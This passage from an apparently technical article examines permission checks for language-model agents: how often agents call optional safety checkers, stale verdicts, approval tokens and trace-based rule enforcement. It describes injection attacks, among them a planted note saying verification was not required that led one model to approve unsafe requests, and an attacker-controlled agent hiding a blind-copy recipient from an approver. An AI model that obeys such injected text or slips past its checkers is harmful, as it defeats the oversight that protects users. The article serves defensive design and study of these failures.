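It is also unclear how optional the guard is. In their instructions for the model that updates the written guidance, Cheng and colleagues call the guard "advisory and fallible", but also say its decisions "govern what may execute in the current episode". The system may therefore combine a check the agent can call with one it cannot avoid.

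Cheng and colleagues ran the agent, based on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, through a stream of 1,024 tasks. About 60 per cent of the tasks included an attack, and the others tested for ordinary unsafe behaviour. In the static version of the system, the guidance and the guard stayed the same. In the evolving version, a second model revised the guidance after every task, and the researchers retrained the guard after the first 512 tasks.

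| System | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 74.7% | 22.7% |
| Agent with the guard | 28.1% | 26.8% |
| Static system | 28.4% | 43.8% |
| Evolving system | 14.0% | 76.1% |

On 300 further tasks that the system had not learned from, 74.7 per cent of the agent's outcomes were unsafe when it worked alone, and it completed 18.7 per cent of the tasks. With the evolved system, 7.7 per cent of its outcomes were unsafe and it completed 81.3 per cent of the tasks. The agent's model stayed the same throughout, which supports the claim that developers can change an agent's behaviour without retraining it. However, the system learned from the benchmark's official verdict on each finished task, and few companies have feedback that good.

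The gains also came mainly from the tasks with attacks, where the share of unsafe outcomes fell from 95.2 per cent for the agent alone to 5.7 per cent for the evolving system. On the other tasks in the stream, the evolving system had slightly more unsafe outcomes than the agent with only the guard, at 26.9 per cent compared with 24.1 per cent. On the 100 tasks without attacks among the 300 further tasks, the evolving system also had more unsafe outcomes than the static one, at 23 per cent compared with 17 per cent.

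None of these figures isolates the effect of CheckGuard. The static system differs from the agent with the guard in all of its written guidance, so the 17-point rise in completed tasks could come from advice such as "do not repeat the same call" as easily as from a well-timed query. The static and evolving systems have the same tool, so the difference between them reflects better guidance and a better guard. Measuring CheckGuard's own effect would require removing it and leaving everything else in place, and the researchers report no such run. They also don't report how often the agent called the tool. If it hardly ever did, the results would provide almost no evidence about voluntary checks.

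## Whether agents call an optional check

A permission query can protect the records under legal hold only if the agent sends it, and in experiments, agents given the choice have varied widely in how often they call such checks. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) offered two Claude models a safety checker. One called it in 93 per cent of episodes and the other in 100 per cent. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) offered four other models a tool that predicts the risks of an action. Those models used it in 25 to 47 per cent of runs on digital office tasks and 0 to 16 per cent of runs on household tasks.

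### Agents that could read independent meters

Xia's agents work for the operator of a simulated electricity network with 26 solar plants. Voltages rise when the plants export more power, so the operator caps their output. Each agent receives requests to raise the caps of a few plants at once. It can approve a request in full or in part, reject it, or refer it to a person. A request is unsafe if it would raise any voltage in the network more than 5 per cent above its nominal value, and every request in the study comes close to that limit.

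The agent sees only an estimate of the voltages, which software computes from sensors, demand forecasts and the plants' own reports. It also has a computer model that predicts the effect of a change. Xia corrupted this evidence in two ways. In some cases an attacker falsified the plants' reports, so an unsafe request looked safe. In others the operator's records put a plant on the wrong phase (one of the network's three live conductors), so the model predicted the voltage rise in the wrong place.

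In Xia's first study, the agents could check the estimate against up to 12 customers' smart meters, whose readings the attacker could not change. They could also run a "probe", a trial release of up to half the requested amount. Both were optional. The table shows how often the agents read a meter and how many unsafe requests ended with a voltage over the limit. The last row shows the results for a script that accepts the estimate without checking it.

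| Proposer | Episodes with a meter reading | Violations, false reports | Violations, false reports and injected note | Violations, wrong phase records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 89% | 0 of 58 | 2 of 29 | 4 of 23 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 0 of 58 | 1 of 29 | 1 of 23 |
| Opus 5.5 | 97% | 0 of 58 | 0 of 29 | 0 of 23 |
| Script that accepts the estimate | None | 58 of 58 | 29 of 29 | 13 of 23 |

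The agents noticed that the meters near the plants read higher than the estimate, and they reduced, rejected or referred the requests. Xia had expected them to fail as the script did, since they had the same misleading estimate. For 86 to 93 per cent of the unsafe requests with false reports, the agent read at least one of the three meters where the true voltage would be highest.

The injected note was a message, supposedly from the company that manages the plants, that verification was not required. With the note present, Haiku approved two unsafe requests in full without reading any meters. Sonnet approved one after reading 12 meters, all at the plants that had made the request and none where the model predicted the largest rise. Xia concludes that one sentence in a data field switched off the habit of checking in two of the three models. That conclusion is too strong, because Sonnet did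 check, though badly, and Haiku's two lapses came in 29 unsafe requests. Across all three models, there were three violations in 87 cases with the note and none in the same cases without it, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.25 on an exact paired test). Haiku's two approvals are still a clear example of the danger, because the agent skipped the check on requests where it needed one.

Xia also tried putting a verification procedure in the prompt. All three models then read meters in every episode, and none approved an unsafe request in full when the reports were false, with or without the note. The procedure did not clearly help with wrong phase records, where violations fell from 4 to 1 for Haiku but rose from 1 to 4 for Sonnet and from 0 to 2 for Opus. The violations that occurred with the procedure had passed its checks, so the agents had followed it, but it was too coarse. Xia later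 applied an enforced gate to the decisions the agents had made without the procedure, and it would have stopped seven of their eight violations.

Because the agents were cautious, they released only 68 to 76 per cent of the power requested when the evidence was sound and the request safe, compared with 96 per cent for the script combined with the enforced gate. Checking also did some harm, because in 7 of the 1,027 episodes with a probe, the agent's own trial release pushed a voltage slightly over the limit.

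### The same checker, optional and required

An agent that reads meters itself must decide which ones to read and what the numbers mean. In a second study, Xia packaged the whole procedure as one tool, `verify_action`. The agent sends its proposed caps, and the tool reads up to eight meters, runs a probe if necessary and returns a verdict. If the tool accepts the caps, it also issues an approval token, a record tied to those exact caps and to the evidence behind the verdict.

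In the voluntary condition, the network carried out whatever the agent submitted. In the required condition, it carried out an approval only if the agent had a token for exactly those caps. The prompts for the two conditions differed by one sentence, and the cases and meter readings were the same. Xia ran Haiku and Sonnet through 298 episodes in each condition, 164 of which had an unsafe request. Every case with false reports also included the injected note.

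For comparison, two scripts first screened each request with the estimate and the computer model. The checking script then submitted only caps that the checker had verified, while the non-checking script never called the checker.

| Proposer | Condition | Episodes that used the checker | Approvals carried out with a token | Violations in 164 unsafe cases | Safe power released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
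| Haiku 5.5 | Voluntary | 93% | 89% | 10 | 77% |
| Haiku 5.5 | Required | 99.7% | 100% | 12 | 72% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Voluntary | 100% | 98% | 11 | 81% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Required | 100% | 100% | 14 | 79% |
| Checking script | Either | 68% | 100% | 11 | 77% |
| Non-checking script | Voluntary | 0% | 0% | 72 | 97% |
| Non-checking script | Required | 0% | No approvals | 0 | 0% |

The note hardly changed Haiku's behaviour this time. Haiku still called the checker in 91 per cent of the episodes that contained the note. Requiring the token raised Haiku's use of the checker but did not reduce either model's violations, which rose slightly. These increases could easily be due to chance (p = 0.73 for Haiku and 0.25 for Sonnet).

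The non-checking script committed 72 violations when checking was voluntary, including all 52 of the unsafe cases with false reports. The voluntary condition therefore let unsafe actions through, and Haiku and Sonnet did not do well merely because the test was easy. The script had no violations once Xia required the token, so the requirement works. It made no difference to Haiku and Sonnet because they were already calling the checker. A company that expects its agent to behave like them would gain little from a requirement, unless a new model, a changed prompt or an attack made the agent behave more like the script, in which case the requirement would help a great deal. It would not make such an agent useful, though, since the script never obtained a token and so released no power at all.

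Xia did not run Haiku and Sonnet on the same cases without `verify_action`, so the difference between 72 violations and 10 or 11 does not measure the benefit of offering a checker. The script accepts the estimate without question, whereas the models in the meter study often caught false reports without a checker. The two studies used different cases, but a rough comparison suggests little benefit for wrong phase records. Haiku had violations in 4 of 23 unsafe requests without the checker and in 9 of 50 with it. Apart from one slight excess during a probe, all the violations in the checker study came from approvals that the checker had wrongly accepted, so more frequent calls could not have prevented them.

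### Agents that rarely asked for a prediction

Zhao and colleagues studied agents on longer tasks. Some were digital workflows, such as filing a compliance report or arranging a group reservation, with rules about which tools and data each agent may use. Others were simulated household chores with hazards, such as pouring water from a kettle near a power strip. Agents could choose to call a predictor, a language model that forecasts what could go wrong, given a proposed action and the safety rules.

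The study compared three conditions. In the first, the agent acted without a predictor. In the optional condition, it could ask the predictor for a forecast but didn't have to follow it. In the required condition, a guard intercepted each proposed action, obtained a forecast and sent the action back for revision if the predicted risk was too high. Each environment's ordinary permissions applied in all three conditions.

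These results come from the digital tasks. Both scores run from 0 to 100. The safety score falls when an agent uses tools, data or channels beyond its limits, and the completion score gives partial credit for unfinished tasks.

| Model | Runs that used the optional predictor | Safety: none / optional / required | Completion: none / optional / required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 47.5% | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 |
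| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 43.9% | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 41.8% | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 25.0% | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 |

For the household tasks, the safety column gives the percentage of runs in which the agent completed the task and passed every safety check.

| Model | Runs that used the optional predictor | Safe success: none / optional / required | Task success: none / optional / required |
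|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 7.1% | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 | 77.6 / 77.6 / 77.6 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 16.0% | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 | 96.2 / 96.8 / 92.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.7% | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 | 98.7 / 96.6 / 94.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 0.0% | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 | 97.5 / 95.0 / 94.0 |

Zhao and colleagues call the rate in the second column "invocation", which their appendix defines as the share of runs with at least one consultation. A run in which the agent takes 20 actions and asks about one of them counts in full, although the agent checked only 5 per cent of its actions. Xia also counted episodes with at least one call, but each of those episodes led up to a single decision. The gap between the two studies is therefore probably wider per action than the percentages suggest.

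On the digital tasks, offering the predictor did not reliably make agents safer. The safety score rose for two models and fell for two. The evidence of a real effect is strongest for Qwen, because Zhao and colleagues repeated its test with predictors built on two other models. Qwen scored 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8 without a predictor and between 72.6 and 73.4 with an optional one, so the optional check may have made this agent slightly less safe.

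GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the predictor in the household tasks, yet its rate of safe success was 5.5 points lower when the tool was available. The forecasts can't have caused that drop, so either the runs varied by chance or the tool's description changed the agent's behaviour. Most of the other household differences between no predictor and an optional one are smaller than 5.5 points, so they are weak evidence that the forecasts had an effect.

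The required check raised the safety score of every model on the digital tasks, by 2.7 to 10.1 points. Unlike Xia's agents, these agents had often skipped the check when it was optional, so there was more to gain from requiring it. The guard could also block an action after an unfavourable forecast, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of blocking from the effect of always consulting the check. Completion fell by 8.4 points for GLM and 4.7 for GPT-5.6-Terra. On household tasks, the required check clearly helped only Gemini, and GLM's rate of safe success fell by 7.1 points.

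Requiring the predictor also greatly increased token use. Digital tasks averaged about 135,000 tokens without the predictor, 288,000 when it was optional and 850,000 when it was required, or 6.31 times the baseline. Household tasks averaged about 45,000, 46,000 and 141,000 tokens respectively, with the required predictor using 3.15 times the baseline. The optional predictor added few tokens in household tasks because the agents rarely called it.

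### Agents that ignored an accurate simulator

The optional condition in that experiment follows earlier work on simulation tools. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models the option of simulating an action before taking it. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling in, pushing boxes to target squares, navigating a room and moving objects with a robot arm. For these tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so it could show an agent precisely what its next move would do.

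The share of runs with at least one simulation ranged from 7 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to nearly 100 per cent for Llama-4-Maverick. GPT-5 used the simulator in 21 per cent of runs, and the smaller GPT-5-mini used it in 61 per cent. In a separate test with questions about pictures, a video model generated the simulations. GPT-5 never used the tool there, and only the two Llama models used it for more than 10 per cent of the questions.

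Qian and colleagues suggest that larger models skip the simulator because they are more confident in their own reasoning, but they did not measure confidence. The simulator may instead not have been worth calling. GPT-5 completed 48 per cent of the interactive tasks with optional access and 47 per cent without it, and six of the nine models did worse on average when they had the simulator.

They also tried instructing models to simulate every action before taking it. GPT-5's success rate then fell to 38 per cent, perhaps partly because each simulation used one of the 15 turns allowed per run. Given this instruction, most models used the simulator at least once in every run, but GPT-5 did so in only 89 per cent of runs, so a prompt instruction cannot guarantee that an agent calls a check. Xia's required condition depended instead on a token, and an approval without one had no effect.

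### Why the rates differ so much

None of these experiments varied one feature at a time, so they don't show why Xia's agents asked often and the others rarely. The choice of model alone could explain the gap. Qian and colleagues found rates from 7 to nearly 100 per cent across models given the same tasks and tool. Xia tested only Claude models, and the other two experiments didn't include any.

The task probably matters too. Xia's agent has to decide whether a request is safe, and calling a safety checker directly helps it do that. An agent that arranges a reservation or crosses a frozen lake has a different goal, and a check interrupts its progress. The same is true of the company's agent, which has to clean up old records, so its developers can't assume it will call the check as often as Haiku and Sonnet did.

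A check is also more attractive if it gives the agent new information. Xia's checker took more meter readings than the agent could take itself. In the main experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the predictor was the same model as the agent, so requesting a forecast was close to asking the agent for a second opinion on its own plan. New information can't be the whole explanation, since most of the models Qian and colleagues tested often ignored a simulator that was exactly right.

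Two of the researchers varied the prompt, which makes its effect easier to see. Xia's written procedure raised Haiku's rate of meter reading from 89 to 100 per cent, and the instruction to simulate raised GPT-5's rate from 21 to 89 per cent. Wording can also lower the rate. Cheng and colleagues told their agent to consult its guard only about actions it already believed the user had authorised, so an agent following those instructions would leave many of its plans unchecked.

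The resources a check uses may discourage agents from calling it, although none of the researchers tested this directly. On the digital tasks, the optional predictor added about 153,000 tokens to the average run, even though only about 40 per cent of runs used it. If all the extra tokens came from those runs, each used nearly 390,000 more on average, almost three times the total for a task without the predictor. Agents sometimes weigh the resources a check would use. Before filing a compliance report, one agent reasoned that a consultation was "defensible and low-cost" and that the filing was irreversible, so it asked.

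That agent had recognised that its action was risky. In Xia's study the risk was always apparent, because the agent worked with voltages close to a known limit. Household hazards can be harder to notice, and an agent that sees nothing wrong has no reason to ask. An agent that does see the hazard may not need to ask either. One agent without a predictor switched off an electric fan before cleaning it because it had already thought of the danger. Household call rates were low even though there was plenty to ask about. GPT-5.6-Terra never called the optional predictor, and it completed 95 per cent of its tasks but achieved confirmed safe success in only 22 per cent.

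### The rate on unsafe proposals

Skipping the check does no harm if the action is permitted. The probability *p*₁ in the chain of four conditions is therefore the rate at which the agent calls the check when it is about to do something forbidden, which can be very different from its overall call rate.

Suppose two agents each propose 1,000 deletions, of which 20 are forbidden. The first agent calls the check for 930 of them but skips it for all 20 forbidden ones. Its overall call rate is 93 per cent, but its call rate on forbidden deletions is zero, so the check prevents none of them. The second agent calls the check for only 100 deletions, but these include 19 of the 20 forbidden ones. Its overall call rate is 10 per cent and its call rate on forbidden deletions is 95 per cent, so at most one forbidden deletion gets through if the verdicts are right and the agent obeys them.

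In general, let *u* be the share of proposals that are unsafe, *r*ᵤ the call rate on those proposals and *r*ₛ the call rate on safe ones. The overall rate *r* is

*r* = *u* × *r*ᵤ + (1 − *u*) × *r*ₛ.

When *u* is small, *r* depends almost entirely on what the agent does with safe proposals. In the worst case every skipped check falls on an unsafe proposal, which gives a lower limit:

*r*ᵤ ≥ 1 − (1 − *r*) / *u*.

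About 55 per cent of the episodes in Xia's checker study had an unsafe request. Haiku called the checker in 93 per cent of all episodes, so it must have called it in at least 87 per cent of the unsafe ones. If only 2 per cent of requests were unsafe, as in the example with deletions, Haiku could reach the same overall rate without ever calling the checker on an unsafe request. Most companies will be closer to the second case, because most of what their agents propose is permitted.

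In the voluntary condition of Xia's study, Haiku and Sonnet made 23 approvals without a matching token, and none caused a violation. In this sample, then, the agents skipped the check only where skipping it was harmless. But with so few cases, the data are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 12 per cent among unverified approvals. A lower overall rate of checking also does not necessarily mean more unverified approvals, since the checking script called the checker in only 68 per cent of episodes, less often than either model, yet never submitted an approval without a token.

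How often an agent asks about unsafe actions, compared with safe ones, depends on what makes them unsafe. If the danger is visible, a careful agent will ask more often. If the danger lies in a fact the agent doesn't have, such as a legal hold, forbidden deletions look like permitted ones, and the agent will ask about both at the same rate. An attacker can make the agent ask less often about unsafe actions than it does overall by placing a note such as Xia's only where the attacker wants to hide an unsafe action.

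A company can give its agent test requests that lead to protected records and count how often it calls the check before trying to delete them. If the agent calls the check before every one of about 60 attempted deletions, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the agent does so at least 95 per cent of the time.

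## Whether the check sees the action that is carried out

An agent that calls the check before every deletion can still delete a record that the policy protects. The checker evaluates the agent's description of the deletion, which the agent then carries out in a separate call. The description may omit a detail that would change the verdict, or the agent may send different arguments when it acts. A fact the verdict relied on may change between the two calls. The policy may also allow each call individually but forbid their combined effect.

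### What a description leaves out

Suppose `check_permission` accepted a sentence instead of a tool's name and arguments. The user tells the agent to tidy the customers table, so the agent asks whether it may "tidy the table". That could mean fixing postcodes or merging duplicates, which the policy allows, so the checker returns "allow". The agent then deletes 412 old records. Its request was truthful, since deleting old records is also a way to tidy a table and "tidy" was the user's word.

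A detailed description can mislead just as badly. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The agent, which an attacker controls, adds a blind copy to the attacker's address and describes the email truthfully except for that copy. Fifteen language models acting as automated approvers all approved the request when they read the agent's description. They all refused it when they read a card that trusted software had built from the email's actual fields, because the card named both recipients.

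Across the whole test, the models caught 30 per cent of attacks when given the agent's text and 98 per cent when given the card. With the card, they also refused 16 per cent of harmless requests that resembled attacks, though Kodathala and colleagues attribute most of those refusals to a placeholder in their test material.

To fix this, the query should contain the exact tool name and arguments that the agent intends to send, not a prose description of the action, as `check_permission` requires in the earlier exchange. Otherwise, the check could approve a deletion because the agent described it as tidying.

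Even the exact arguments of a call may not show what it will do. If the tool is `run_script` and the argument is `cleanup.py`, the checker receives the whole call but can't determine from it what the script does. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a system for agents that act by writing code, which scans the finished code for sensitive tools and pauses for approval before the code runs. The scan would find that `cleanup.py` calls `delete_records`, but the record numbers may come from a search that the script hasn't run yet. Only a check on each tool call as the script makes it would have those numbers.

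A call's arguments also don't list its effects. In some databases, deleting a customer deletes the customer's invoices too, but the `delete_records` call looks the same whether or not that happens. In the system that *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes, an approval therefore covers the result: which items should change and to what values, with other business data left unchanged. Someone has to work out that result beforehand, and the researchers wrote the task specifications for their experiments by hand.

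### Arguments that change after the verdict

In the earlier exchange, nothing ensures that the `delete_records` call deletes the same 409 records that the check allowed. The agent might repeat the search and send all 412. It might also copy the list wrongly, since the model has to write out 409 five-digit numbers and one wrong digit can identify another customer's record. In both cases the log would contain an "allow" followed by a deletion that the checker never assessed.

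The software around the agent can also change a call after it has been approved. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes, the software that runs an agent's loop and its tool calls. In four of the eight runtimes they could test for this, something other than the approver could alter an approved call. One way was through a hook, which is custom code that runs at a set moment.

European rules for remote payments address a similar problem by requiring "dynamic linking". The code a payer uses to approve a payment must be valid only for the amount and payee that the payer was shown. Kodathala and colleagues apply the same standard to agents. An approval protects an action only if it "commits to exactly the action that executes" and a compromised agent can't produce it.

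### The gap between check and use

Even when a query has the right arguments, the verdict can be out of date by the time the agent acts. At 10:00 the checker finds no holds on the 409 records. At 10:02 the legal department places a hold on record 10533, and at 10:03 the agent deletes the record.

Programmers have known about this flaw since the 1970s. On Unix, some programs run with the administrator's powers even when an ordinary user starts them. Before such a program writes to a file that the user has named, it should check whether the user has permission to write to that file. The program can do this with `access()`, which is a permission query, and then open the file with `open()`.

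*Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) shows how an attacker can exploit the gap between `access()` and `open()`. The program calls `access()` on `/tmp/X`, a file the attacker may write to, and the check passes. Before the program calls `open()`, the attacker deletes the file and makes `/tmp/X` a second name for the system's password file. The program then opens the password file with the administrator's powers, and the attacker can write to it. Several versions of xterm, a widely used terminal program, had this flaw. Bishop and Dilger call it a "time-of-check-to-time-of-use" flaw, now usually shortened to TOCTOU, and credit two earlier research projects with describing it.

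The manual page for the call, Linux man-pages' *access(2)* (2026), still warns that checking with `access()` before opening a file "creates a security hole" and that "the use of this system call should be avoided" for that purpose. It recommends that the program temporarily switch to the user's identity and then call `open()`. The operating system then checks the user's permission as part of opening the file, so the program doesn't need a separate query.

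Bishop and Dilger trace the flaw to how programs refer to files. The system looks up a path name such as `/tmp/X` afresh at every call, so the name can lead to a different file each time. A file descriptor, the number that `open()` returns, stays attached to one file. An agent's query can likewise identify records by description or by number. The description "all accounts closed before October 2019" may match different records the next time the database looks them up, while a list of 409 record numbers always refers to the same records. But facts about those records can still change, such as whether one is under a legal hold.

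### Stale checks in language-model agents

With an agent, the gap often lasts seconds, because the model has to read the result of one call before it writes the next. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first study of the flaw in such agents. Lilienthal and Hong took the 66 ordinary user tasks in AgentDojo that need at least two tool calls, covering banking, Slack, travel and office work. They judged by hand that 56 were open to the flaw, because an early call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call relies on it being unchanged.

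They then tried three defences, mainly with GPT-4o:

| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | A model rewords the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later | Vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 |
| Monitoring | Software halts the agent when its calls match a pair of tools that GPT-4o has labelled as risky | It detected 25% of vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14% in the agent's plans |
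| Tool fusing | One tool performs the check and the action together | The average gap in Slack tasks fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds |

With all three in place, the share of executed runs that contained the flaw fell from 12 to 8 per cent. On 66 tasks, that is a drop from about eight runs to five, which could be chance. The shorter gap is firmer evidence. However, a fused tool gives the model no chance to consider the check's result before the action runs, so the tool itself has to contain the rule for whether to go ahead. Such a rule is easy to write for legal holds but hard to write for anything that takes judgement.

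There is still little research on the subject. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey from July 2026, lists only two papers on the flaw in agents, the study by Lilienthal and Hong and one about agents that operate a web browser.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten browser agents on nine purpose-built cases and five real websites. In one case, the user tells the agent to buy a ticket if it costs no more than $600. The page shows $500, the agent decides to buy, and the price changes to $700 before the agent clicks. All ten agents failed on at least one kind of change. Agents that selected a button by its identity often coped when a pop-up moved the page, while those that clicked on a screen position did not. Selecting the right button did not help with the ticket, because only the price had changed.

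Jiang and colleagues propose a monitor that watches the page while the model plans and cancels the action if the page changes. This cuts the gap between the check and the action from seconds to about a tenth of a second. Some gap remains because an agent can't stop someone else's website from changing. A company that keeps its list of legal holds in the same database as its records can remove the gap, because one transaction can check for holds and delete the records without allowing any other change in between.

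### An approval token, step by step

An approval token links a verdict to the call that follows it. Calls to Xia's electricity network needed a token in the required condition, and the customer database could have the same rule.

The design in *Approval Laundering* (2026) ties each approval to seven fields: the person the agent acts for, the agent, the session, the tool, a hash of the arguments, the scope and an expiry time. A hash is a short value computed from data, and in practice any change to the data changes the hash. The server computes the approval token with a secret key that it never gives the agent, and it keeps the token instead of returning it. The agent therefore can't forge or edit an approval.

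In the records case, the token should also identify the evidence behind the verdict. Here is an invented example for query `q-72`, the one that the checker allowed:

```json
{
  "token_id": "t-72",
  "user": "m.ortiz",
  "agent": "records-agent",
  "task": "clean-up-18",
  "tool": "delete_records",
  "arguments_hash": "9b41...e07c",
  "holds_list_version": 318,
  "issued": "10:00",
  "expires": "10:05",
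  "used": false
}
```

The deletion then goes like this:

1. At 10:00 the checker allows the query, sorts the 409 record numbers, computes their hash and stores the token. The agent receives only the identifier `t-72`.
2. At 10:01 the agent calls `delete_records` with the 409 numbers and `t-72`.
3. A program in front of the database looks up the token. It sorts and hashes the numbers that it has just received, and the result matches the stored hash. The tool, user, agent and task match too, and the token has neither expired nor been used.
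4. The program reads the list of holds again. It is still version 318, so the verdict stands.
5. The program marks the token as used and deletes the records.

Now suppose that the agent miscopies one number at step 2 and sends 10517, which is under a legal hold, in place of 10533. The call still contains 409 numbers, so a comparison of the totals would reveal nothing. The hash is different, however, and the program refuses the call. The token also fails in other cases:

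| What happens after the verdict | What the program finds | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends 10517 in place of 10533 | The hashes differ | Send the right numbers or a new query |
| The legal department adds a hold at 10:02 and the agent acts at 10:03 | The list is now version 319 | Send a new query |
| The agent acts at 10:07 | The token has expired | Send a new query |
| The agent sends the same call twice | The token is already used | Send a new query if it still needs to delete anything |

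Some of these refusals will be unnecessary. The new hold may concern a customer outside the batch, and then the second query takes a little time and returns the same verdict. Comparing hashes also causes refusals when the agent writes the same call in a harmlessly different way. Kodathala and colleagues convert every call to a standard form before hashing it. Their form puts field names in a fixed order but doesn't reorder lists, so the checker in the example sorts the record numbers itself.

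The token is marked as used before the deletion starts so that two simultaneous calls can't both rely on it. *Agenra* (2026) applies a similar rule to its single-use permits, which are used up even if the tool then fails. This is strict but sensible because a failed deletion may already have removed some of the records, and the agent should find out which ones before it tries again.

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes another design, in which the system saves the complete call when it asks for approval and runs the saved version once it has approval. The agent doesn't have to send the arguments again, so it can't miscopy a number when repeating them. The facts can still change while the call waits, perhaps for hours, so this design also needs the second look at the list of holds.

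If the program in front of the database can repeat the whole check at step 4, it hardly needs the token, because it can apply the company's four rules to the call and ignore the earlier verdict. Tokens are useful when part of the decision is hard to repeat, such as the records manager's consent to a batch of 600 or a series of meter readings. The token then records the result of that part, and the program re-checks only the facts it can look up quickly. The expiry time limits how long the company relies on the recorded result. Neither the token nor the re-check protects records that the agent can delete without a token.

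### Allowed steps and forbidden sequences

Suppose the agent is also allowed to correct errors in customer records. It finds an account that closed in 2021, decides that the year must be a typing error for 2012 and changes it. Later it asks the checker whether it may delete the record. The checker reads the closing date from the database, finds 2012 and returns "allow". The arguments were exact and the checker read the current data, but the edit and the deletion together remove a record that the seven-year rule protects.

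A checker can't catch this if it considers each query on its own. It needs a history of the agent's calls and rules about that history. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system, Agent-C. Agent-C keeps a trace, a list of every tool call with its arguments, its output and the relevant state of the company's systems just before the call. Developers write rules about the trace with five predicates: `Forall`, `Exists`, `Before`, `After` and `Seq`.

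The rule `Before(P, φ₁, P′, φ₂)` means that whenever the agent calls tool *P* and condition *φ*₁ holds, it must already have called tool *P*′ in a way that satisfies *φ*₂. If *T*ₜ is the tool that the agent calls at step *t*, the rule is

∀*t*: (*T*ₜ = *P* and *φ*₁) ⇒ ∃*t*′ < *t*: (*T*ₜ′ = *P*′ and *φ*₂).

One of the researchers' examples comes from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. A customer asks to return a camera, and the agent must confirm who she is before it looks at her order. Agent-C enforces this as follows:

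1. The agent proposes `get_order_details` with the order number.
2. Agent-C looks up who owns the order and adds the proposed call to the end of the trace.
3. It passes the trace and the rules to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true.
4. The trace contains no earlier identity check, so the conditions contradict each other. Agent-C rejects the call before it runs, and the model generates another.
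5. The agent calls `find_user_id_by_email`. If the result matches the owner of the order, the solver will now accept `get_order_details`.

At step 3, the solver determines whether any continuation of the trace could satisfy the rules. This matters for `After`. For example, a rule that the agent must close every file it opens isn't broken while a file is open, but the agent isn't allowed to finish the task until it has closed the file.

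For the altered closing date, the company could use `Seq`, which describes one call followed by another, to forbid the agent from changing a record's closing date and then deleting that record. Rules can also read values from the company's systems, such as the number of records deleted so far that day.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. A task counted as completed only if the agent also followed the rules.

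| Model and tasks | Runs within the rules: without / with Agent-C | Tasks completed: without / with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% / 100% | 76.5% / 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% / 100% | 42.0% / 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% / 100% | 71.0% / 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% / 100% | 38.0% / 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% / 100% | 25.5% / 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% / 100% | 17.3% / 35.8% |

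Agent-C's developers also wrote 17 retail tasks in which a user tries to make the agent break the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful action in 29.4 per cent of these tasks without Agent-C and in none with it.

The 100 per cent figures follow from the design, because the solver rejects any call that would break a rule. They do not show whether the rules are the right ones. The completion rates are more informative, because a strict guard could easily have stopped agents from finishing their work, but every model finished more of it with Agent-C. Agent-C did slow the work down, and Qwen3-32B's average time per task rose from 333 to 480 seconds.

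Agent-C is an enforced check, and a voluntary check would have trouble doing the same job. If the checker's history contained only the agent's queries, the history would miss a corrected closing date that the agent never asked about, so it has to come from a log of the calls that ran. Agent-C also assumes that no other process changes the data while it works, so it would need another check at the moment of deletion to catch a hold that the legal department adds at 10:02.

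### A checker that relies on the agent's own account

Some of the rules in the Agent-C experiments require the customer's consent. For these, Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool, `action_confirmed`, which records the consent in the trace. The entry proves only that the agent called the tool. If the agent mistook "maybe later" for a yes, the entry would be false, and a correctly working solver would still allow the call that needed consent.

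Authensor, the firm that audits evaluation software, uses the term "trust boundary" failure in its README on Glama for cases where an evaluator's score depends on something the evaluated system can influence. A permission check can fail in the same way. The altered closing date was one example, since the agent had changed the data on which the verdict depended.

The danger is more direct when the checker is itself a language model and reads the agent's text. The checker's context then contains both the policy and the agent's stated purpose, and the checker may accept a claim such as "the legal team has cleared these records" as fact. The agent may be repeating, in its own words and with no intent to deceive, a claim that an attacker put in a customer's file. Kodathala and colleagues tested false descriptions on a simulated approver that compared each request with the user's task. The attacks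 succeeded 54 per cent of the time when the approver read the agent's text and 3 per cent when it read the trusted card.

Leaving out the agent's explanation would remove this influence, but whether an action is permissible sometimes depends on its purpose. Sending a customer's file to an outside law firm is correct if the user asked for it and a serious breach if not. The checker can tell from the user's original request, if the host application passes that request on directly instead of relying on the agent's summary. If the checker also has to read the agent's explanation, its developers can let the explanation make a verdict stricter but never more lenient. An explanation could then change "allow" to "escalate" but could not overturn a denial.

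## Whether the verdict is right

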